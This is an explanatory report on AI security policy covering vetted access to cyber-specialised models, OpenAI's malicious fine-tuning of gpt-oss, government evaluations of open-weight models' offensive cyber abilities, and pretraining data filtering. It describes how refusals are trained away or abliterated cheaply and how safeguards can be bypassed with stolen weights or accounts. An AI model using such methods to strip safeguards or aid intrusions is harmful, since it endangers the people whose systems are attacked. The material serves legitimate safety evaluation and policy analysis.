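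On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

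The Pentagon hasn't waited for the outcome. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had an interest in making the change look easy. iNews24 reported that the replacement took about two months longer than planned because so many systems contained Claude.

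Smaller companies have benefited too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) described generals and investors calling defence start-ups within weeks of the ban. With that many alternatives, a developer can refuse to let the military use its model for a given purpose, but the military can still use another company's.

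## Who should be allowed to use a model specialised for cybersecurity?

Anthropic could name the two military uses it objected to, but nobody can write such a short list of unacceptable uses for cybersecurity, the protection of computers and data from attack, because defenders spend much of their time doing what attackers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore offer their least restricted security tools only to people and organisations they have checked, a practice called vetted access.

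### What defenders and attackers have in common

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner wouldn't allow, and an exploit is a working way to use that flaw. Suppose a hospital hires a tester to check the security of its online booking system. The tester looks for a vulnerability, triggers it again to confirm it is real, and may build an exploit to learn how far an intruder could get. A thief who wants the patients' records would follow the same steps.

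The differences between the tester and the thief lie outside the code. The tester has the hospital's permission and works on a spare copy of the system, or on machines the hospital has agreed to, while the thief attacks the live system. The tester then reports the flaw so that the software's maker can patch it, and tries the exploit again to check that the patch works. The thief keeps the flaw secret and uses or sells it. A model that receives a request for an exploit has no reliable way to check any of this, and a thief can claim to be a tester.

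Working exploits are useful to defenders because software makers often have more reports than they can handle, and an exploit shows which flaws are urgent. OpenAI used its GPT-6 Cyber model to show that 30 known problems in the Firefox browser were more severe than previously reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Companies have long paid for penetration tests, which are attacks on their own systems. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that most AI developers haven't accepted the idea of using attacks for defence and avoid all offensive security work.

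GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system on many servers, but built working exploits for only 948 of them, so exploitation is a further step that often fails. O'Shei (2026) slightly exaggerates in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* by writing that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit for it. Because exploitation is a further step, a developer can help customers find and fix flaws while withholding help with exploits. This gives limited protection, because someone who has found a flaw with one model can take it to another.

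### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's general models were already good at security work before it made specialised ones. In capture-the-flag exercises, the player breaks into a deliberately weakened system to find hidden text. The models' success rate in these exercises rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The company began training its models specifically for cybersecurity safety with GPT-5.2. But Shao (2026) points out in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that restrictions on general models can also block legitimate security work.

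On 14 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that the model refused fewer security requests than GPT-5.4 and could analyse compiled software, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell programs, without the source code. Defenders need this to inspect suspicious attachments, because criminals don't supply their malware's source code. Attackers could use it to look for flaws in commercial programs. OpenAI called the analysis a new capability, but didn't say whether GPT-5.4 had been unable to do it or had refused to.

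A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, and GPT-5.6-Cyber came in August. OpenAI trained the newer model both to refuse less and to do better at tasks such as finding zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), it responded to 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on. This test measured the model's willingness to answer, not whether its answers were correct.

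GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, is a security-tuned version of the general model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated its cyber capability Critical under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safeguards to measured risks. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High, one level lower. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a Critical model can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack it "without a person guiding each step".

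The rating doesn't show that the specialised training made the model Critical, because Astra was already rated Critical when OpenAI released it in September. Astra, a general-purpose model, came out only 24 days after Axios reported on the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, and had a higher rating.

### What the tests measured

The best-known result concerns the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to a machine's resources. Shao reports that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same research software. GPT-6 Cyber's exploits could let someone who already has an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model breaks into a computer from outside.

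In another test, ExploitGym, the model is told about a vulnerability and has to exploit it, so the test doesn't measure the ability to find flaws. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny. The Firefox work did involve finding flaws. In code that experts had inspected for years, it uncovered 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity.

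These comparisons can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of a better starting model. The security company Irregular tested Astra itself and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Much of GPT-6 Cyber's advantage over older models therefore probably comes from Astra. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with Astra would be more informative, but Shao reports only that the specialised model did better on most cyber tasks.

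OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within an authorised scope, meaning the systems that a tester has permission to examine. For example, while testing a copy of the hospital's booking system, the model might find a password for the live one. It should then stop, rather than use the password to pursue its task. But OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the limit as "the scope that researchers set". The protection therefore depends on an honest user, since a thief could list the hospital's live system as authorised.

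### The developer makes the riskier version

People outside Meta removed refusals from Llama, whereas OpenAI itself makes its Cyber models refuse less and teaches them more about attacking software. The company can justify this only by controlling who uses the models. OpenAI argues that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and depends partly on the user and how much access they get.

Most ways of classifying models work poorly for GPT-6 Cyber. A rule for downstream modifiers, who change a model that another party developed, would not cover it, because OpenAI developed both versions. A capability threshold would cover it, but would also cover Astra, which OpenAI deployed broadly. Fortune (2026) reports, however, that only certain partners get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A refusal test would distinguish the two models, but would penalise GPT-6 Cyber for answering questions it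 was made to answer. To judge whether the release was safe, an inspector would have to examine the customer list as well as the model.

Relying more on vetting users and less on model refusals also makes theft of the weights more dangerous. Someone who stole GPT-6 Cyber's weights would bypass OpenAI's identity checks and have a model that already refuses less, whereas someone who stole Astra's would still have to train away its refusals.

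### How vetted access works

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals verified their identity with a photograph of a government document, which the company Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). Organisations could request access for a whole team. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access. Individual applicants must be at least 18, and organisations describe their security work and how they want to use the models. OpenAI then considers each applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely before deciding whether to approve them.

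The next step is to secure the account. OpenAI requires individuals to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password isn't enough. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, staff at organisations in the higher tier must log in through their employer's own system (single sign-on) and give a second proof of identity. When someone leaves, the employer can close their access along with their email.

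Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Axios's figures for the GPT-5.6 models show how much they differ.

| Access | Intended work | Advanced security requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| General GPT-5.6 Sol | General use | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating incidents, checking patches | 2% |
| Daybreak Red with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Authorised vulnerability research, exploit testing, simulated attacks | 95% |

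This test included requests to get past login checks and to combine several exploits into one attack. Blue customers get almost no more help with such work than the public does. Blue is meant for work that seldom requires an exploit, so deciding who gets access to Red matters most for limiting misuse.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, all Red organisations are eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval. OpenAI first gave access to a select group of Red customers and said in November that it would extend access to the rest over the following weeks.

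Even after OpenAI approves a customer, it limits Daybreak to authorised defensive work, and its usage policies and other safeguards still apply. It can also restrict arrangements that prevent it from seeing how a customer uses the model, such as zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep the customer's requests or the model's answers. Security companies have a good reason to want this, because a record of their requests may describe unfixed flaws that an attacker could exploit. But without a record, it is harder for OpenAI to notice that a customer who claimed to be testing a hospital's software has moved on to a bank's.

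### Anthropic's narrower release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a week before OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity*, OpenAI contrasted its own approach with a tool limited to a small group of major companies. OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argued against both unrestricted release and confining advanced capabilities to "a small number of selected organizations".

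In practice, the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic was weaker. OpenAI's first releases came to look more like Anthropic's as its models became more capable, although OpenAI still promised to widen access later. Only users in the highest tiers of Trusted Access could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. In June, OpenAI gave an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. GPT-6 Cyber also went to a small group first.

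A small group of users is easier to supervise. A company with 30 customers can telephone any of them about a strange request, while one with thousands has to rely on identity documents and automatic monitoring. But a regional hospital or a small software company is unlikely to be among the 30. It may still benefit when larger companies find flaws in software they both use, but nobody will be using the model to check software written by its own staff.

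Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives vetted users access to capabilities its public models might block. Shao reports that Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber safeguards. If a company's general model is already skilled enough, the company can therefore offer a more permissive model without training a specialised security model.

### What defenders have fixed

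The clearest benefit so far is in Firefox. Mozilla released fixes for it soon after receiving OpenAI's reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber had earlier found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web page code. OpenAI reported both to Google, which had fixed one by the time famesystems' *Cybersecurity & Protection* described them. O'Shei describes an automated system that found and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities in Linux.

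These results show that such models can help defenders, but they show little about what approved customers achieve, because OpenAI's own researchers found the Firefox flaws. The largest figure comes from April, when OpenAI counted more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities that developers had fixed with help from Codex Security, a tool that monitors code and proposes repairs. That is good evidence for giving defenders AI tools, but the count predates GPT-5.4-Cyber, so it doesn't show how much a less restricted model adds.

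Judging vetted access would require knowing how many flaws approved customers fixed that they couldn't have fixed with the general model, and how often approved accounts were involved in attacks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AISI to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Those evaluations can provide partial evidence about the model itself, but they don't measure the effects of vetted access.

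### Stolen accounts and unseen customers

Identity checks establish who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A hardware key makes it much harder to break in with a stolen password, but it won't stop an employee from running searches for a friend, or malware from taking over a computer after its owner has logged in. At a large company, a single approval may also cover hundreds of people.

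OpenAI also lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco build its models into security products and services for their own customers. Many organisations that would never apply for access can then use the models, but OpenAI may know much less about who is using them and why. It acknowledged this problem in April and said that access through other companies' platforms might come with limits.

The risk of stolen accounts is a reason to check how people use the model as well as who they are. It is not a strong reason to abandon vetted access, because releasing a permissive model publicly would give people the same abilities without the need to steal an account. OpenAI can also close a stolen account, but the damage depends on how quickly the company notices. A thief who finds a serious flaw in an afternoon may not need the account again.

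### Volunteers and the cost of access

Much of the software companies rely on is open source, and volunteers maintain some of it in their spare time. O'Shei worries that vetted access will protect businesses that can afford it, while independent maintainers face automated attacks without the same help. Price adds to the problem. According to TrustList, GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million fragments of text it reads and $100 per million it writes. At those rates, a review that read 50 million fragments and wrote 5 million would cost $1,500, which is a lot for a volunteer.

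OpenAI has tried to reach these maintainers in other ways. By April it had offered free security scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects and set up a $10 million grant programme. It also runs Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November, it opened early defensive testing of Astra to more individual researchers through Daybreak Blue.

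That addresses the complaint about access, but does less about the shortage of time. A volunteer who receives 40 accurate reports still has to understand each one and make sure the fix doesn't break anything, so help with patches is more useful to them than a login to GPT-6 Cyber. It also carries less risk, because an expert can use the model and send the maintainer only the results.

### Who decides?

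OpenAI wrote in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and more automatic decisions. An identity check can be objective and automatic, but one of OpenAI's current criteria is whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which requires judgement. A researcher at a famous security company can point to years of published work, while a 19-year-old who has just started finding bugs can't, even if both have honest intentions.

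So OpenAI does decide who gets the strongest tools, even if it would prefer not to. Applicants it refuses can still defend themselves with general models and ordinary security software, but a company could be left testing its product with a weaker model than its competitor uses. Governments can also intervene, as with the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, but a public licensing office would find it just as hard to tell an honest beginner from a criminal. Publishing the reasons for a refusal and giving applicants the right to have someone else review it would make the decision fairer, whether a company or a government makes it.

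### When downloadable models catch up

Vetted access works only while people can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by ten months, which fits the estimate by Bengio and colleagues, people could download a model comparable to GPT-6 Cyber by September 2027. The open model's developer wouldn't need to release a security edition, because users could train away a general model's refusals. OpenAI expects the gap between specialised and general models to close as well, writing in April that future models' capabilities "will rapidly exceed even the best purpose-built models of today".

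O'Shei concludes that restricting access gives defenders time. How much this helps depends on how they use it. If they find a flaw in the hospital's booking system in January and install the patch in February, an attacker with an open-weight model in September can no longer exploit it. The extra months don't help if the same flaw is in an old scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business and can't issue a patch.

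A head start also helps less with software that people haven't written yet. OpenAI wants developers to check this code for flaws as they write it. A company that keeps its code private until release can run those checks before an attacker sees the code, but when volunteers develop a program in public, an attacker can examine each change as soon as they post it.

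## Can a developer find out before release what others could turn a model into?

OpenAI can close the account of a GPT-6 Cyber customer who misuses the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cut off users this way, so it has to judge the risk before release by predicting what other people's fine-tuning will do to the model.

A developer gets only part of the answer by testing the version it plans to publish. Developers of open-weight models have often estimated harm by reporting how many dangerous requests the model refused, but anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. For example, the released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored above the company's estimate for human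 experts, about 20 per cent.

That result comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). Before the release of gpt-oss, they fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's imagined adversary

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes. The study used the larger one, which has 117 billion weights and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to estimate what such an adversary could achieve. They described the training only in general terms and kept the altered weights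 private.

This adversary is closer to a state agency than to a lone criminal. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. The imagined adversary mainly lacks OpenAI's data and experience.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model performed about as well as before on general benchmarks. They then tried to make it more capable in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They didn't do the same for AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks, because they thought the model was so far below a worrying level that a little extra training wouldn't matter.

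### Biology: mostly lost refusals and a web browser

For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while answering and gave it specialist questions to practise on. They gave it more practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where early experiments had shown the largest gap between the model and human experts. They compared the result with o3, the strongest general OpenAI model in the study's comparison, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

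| Internal test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Higher |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above most individuals, below their consensus |
| Errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
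| Errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher | Lower |

The one-point lead over o3 is best treated as a tie. The study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while OpenAI's model card reports results for the release version, and o3 scored higher there on that test as well.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

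Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lost refusals and the browser. The training therefore seems to have helped the model share what it already knew and look things up, more than it taught the model new biology. This is more worrying in one respect, because an adversary could get much of the improvement without a specialist dataset.

### Cybersecurity: hardly any improvement

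For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained 3 percentage points below o3's. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, because the model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of attempts and found something useful in only 4 per cent. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches and mishandled its tools, which had little to do with security. Extra security exercises did little to fix these problems, which OpenAI had already tried to reduce in the model's general training.

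An attacker could also simply keep trying. To estimate how much that would help, the researchers fitted a version of the pass@k formula that allows for attempts failing in similar ways:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. The fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but someone attacking a bank's live systems would probably be detected long before then.

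### From scores to a decision

OpenAI's threshold for serious concern was the High level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues also judged that the release might add slightly, but not significantly, to what open-weight models could do in biology. They write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

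The comparison with o3 supports the claim about the High threshold, but it is weak evidence about marginal risk. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what someone could get by tricking the hosted model. The public couldn't use that version. A downloadable model weaker than that version could still give people help they couldn't get from OpenAI's servers, so the comparison with other open-weight models matters more.

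That comparison was unequal because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not its rivals'. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what the other models could become. An equal comparison would probably have made the release of gpt-oss look even less significant, since a retrained Kimi K2 might have matched the retrained gpt-oss. But the comparison also leaves open whether gpt-oss is unusually easy to fine-tune or run, which the researchers list among the factors their scores don't measure.

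The baseline changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then two other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and follow-up tests showed that these models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, even though its own capabilities had not changed.

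A marginal-risk test therefore lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the rest. Because small increases can add up over a series of releases, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well. The two tests can conflict. Once one downloadable model reaches High in biology, the next developer would have to withhold an equally capable model under an absolute limit but could publish it under a marginal test.

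A developer can reasonably argue for publishing in that case, since withholding the second model won't remove the first and may deprive hospitals and researchers of a better tool. But a second model can add risk if it is cheaper, easier to run or better at the languages its users speak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It also notes that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm later fine-tuning will make possible, and proposes fixed triggers for repeating the comparison.

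### How much could the study have missed?

"Worst-case" slightly overstates what OpenAI measured. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a determined adversary might do better, such as using more varied training data, software that divides a task among several copies of the model, or further pre-training on material OpenAI had filtered out. Their security exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of their biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

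OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. As a result, it added a laboratory test and more training on finding errors in procedures. It declined to use, in every test, a stronger method of choosing among several attempts, arguing that experiments elsewhere suggested little extra benefit.

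The passage of time is a bigger problem than any of these omissions. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the training methods and tools of 2025, but people can still download it in 2027 and improve it with the methods available then. A pre-release test therefore estimates the worst case only for a limited period. An adversary in 2027 would probably start from a newer model, though, so the results for gpt-oss can't justify later releases.

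### Who tested their models in 2026?

The American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate the model's hidden abilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond existing open-weight models, but the card gives no scores for those versions.

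Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to draw out worst-case capabilities, and tests by four outside organisations. The company considers it necessary but not sufficient to show that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities, and it also considered whether the ease of customising its Inkling model might make existing abilities easier to misuse. It favours releasing some models in stages, starting with monitored access, then hosted fine-tuning, and then open weights if the evidence allows. The company sells a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in the middle stage. But the idea has merit, because real customers will try things that a test team didn't think of while the provider can still withdraw the model.

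The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tested its models both with refusals and after abliteration, a technique that removes refusals by altering the part of a model's internal activity associated with them. The tests covered disinformation, child sexual abuse, weapons and other dual-use risks in five languages. The project also gave early access to a security company and two Swiss government bodies. The results went into a report with a recommendation on whether to release the models. Abliteration shows what a model can already do once it stops refusing, but not what it could learn from a new dataset, so the Apertus tests correspond to only the first half of OpenAI's method.

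The leading Chinese developers have published much less. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai reported no results for cyber capabilities or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai may have run tests privately, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished results.

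### What government evaluators found

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building exploits. CAISI didn't test a version without refusals. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only what a person can achieve through prompts.

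Britain's AISI reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like the best hosted models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Its estimate covers only cybersecurity, while CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across a wider range of abilities.

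Low prices add to the risk. At advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far on average, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the company released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly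 protected systems that an attacker has already entered.

A year earlier, gpt-oss and o3 had failed to complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks. The simulations are different, but the contrast is large enough to show why developers can learn little about a release today by comparing it with 2025 models. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, and Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*, reported the release of the weights within days.

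Outsiders who test a hosted model before release usually can't retrain it freely, because they don't have the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can test what retraining does, but by then the results can't affect the decision to release them. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes a study of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5. After an expert spent about ten hours and less than $500 on computing, the model's refusals on standard tests fell from 100 to 5 per cent, and it kept nearly all its abilities. Moonshot could have afforded that test before publishing. A developer could also give an outside laboratory the weights on a secure machine for a few weeks, so that others wouldn't have to rely on the developer's own conclusions.

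The low cost is also a reason to report results at several budgets. The $500 result shows what a small criminal group might do, while OpenAI's seven-figure test is more relevant to what a government might do.

### Testing for surveillance, fraud and targeting

Most pre-release testing focuses on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies three main methods for testing in those areas, which are automatic tests, experts who try to misuse the model, and trials that measure how much the model helps people. It calls evaluation methods immature, partly because testers often don't explain how they ran their tests.

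There are exceptions. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a terrorism benchmark that separately measures whether a model is willing to help and how useful its help would be. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges developers to take conventional threats as seriously as weapons of mass destruction. The UK fraud tests also included two uncensored models, but not the models they came from.

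Developers could adapt existing methods. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans, and 67 experts graded them against thresholds set in advance. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds after changes to reduce the risk. For an open-weight release, the developer would also need to test the model without those safeguards, since users might remove them. A fraud test could use the same approach, with volunteers who agree to receive deceptive messages and researchers who never take any money.

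Such a test would have to measure scale as well as quality. Suppose a criminal has £1,000. Paying people to write messages costs £5 per target and deceives 2 per cent of targets, so the criminal reaches 200 people and finds four victims. A fine-tuned model costs 5p per target and deceives only 0.5 per cent, but it reaches 20,000 people and finds 100 victims. A panel grading single messages would conclude that the model was worse than a human fraudster, although it found 25 times as many victims. For cloned voices and faces, the test should also measure how many recordings or photographs of a person the model needs.

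To test for surveillance uses, a developer could fine-tune the model to match faces, using pictures of people who had consented, and then measure how often it makes mistakes when searching a collection of realistic size. Size matters because a system that wrongly matches one face in 100,000 would produce about ten false matches in each search of a million faces. To test how well the model can work out where photographs were taken, the developer should include scenes without signs, where specialised training is most likely to help, and compare the results and cost with those of existing tools.

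A test of whether a model can be fine-tuned for targeting should measure what share of the vehicles it flags are civilian when civilian vehicles greatly outnumber military ones, and how many labelled examples it needs to learn a new type of vehicle. But a commercial developer doesn't have an army's drone footage, so it would probably underestimate what the army could achieve.

Deciding what score should stop a release would be harder. OpenAI can set a limit on how much help a model gives novices with biological weapons, because almost no legitimate user needs that help. But an airport and a secret police force both want accurate face matching, so a developer can't decide whether to release a model based on a high score alone.

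## Can a model be made to resist harmful fine-tuning?

A developer that gets a worrying result from a pre-release test can withhold the model or try to make it more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning is common. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face has thousands of versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed. Hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release.

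Developers can leave hazardous material out of the original training data, or train the model so that later harmful fine-tuning takes more time or resources. If they keep the weights on their own servers, they can also screen the fine-tuning jobs that customers submit.

### Leaving hazardous material out

Refusals are easy to train away because the knowledge they withhold is still in the model's weights. If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it, which takes data as well as computing power.

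In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model learned from the full collection of text, and others from versions without material on dual-use biology.

The filter had two stages, the second of which was optional. Software first searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92 per cent of the documents using very little computing. A small language model could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones, such as an ordinary biology lesson. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main training and 9.4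 per cent from a shorter final phase. Even with both stages, filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The standard test was too easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when guessing should score 25. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

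The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, over 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models were still substantially resistant, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects.

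The attack took only 17 hours on two chips and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more, but they think good data would be the main obstacle. The collection that supplied their attack data and test questions cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Data could plausibly be the main obstacle for a lone attacker, but the study didn't measure how much an attacker needs, and a state laboratory may already have enough.

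Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking made them less able to do so, and combining it with filtering protected better against some attacks than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A model with a web browser can fetch such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search unaided, although a model that can read a thousand papers overnight is more useful than a list of search results.

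This weakness could be useful for a hosted model, because the provider could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted scientists.

### Removing words instead of documents

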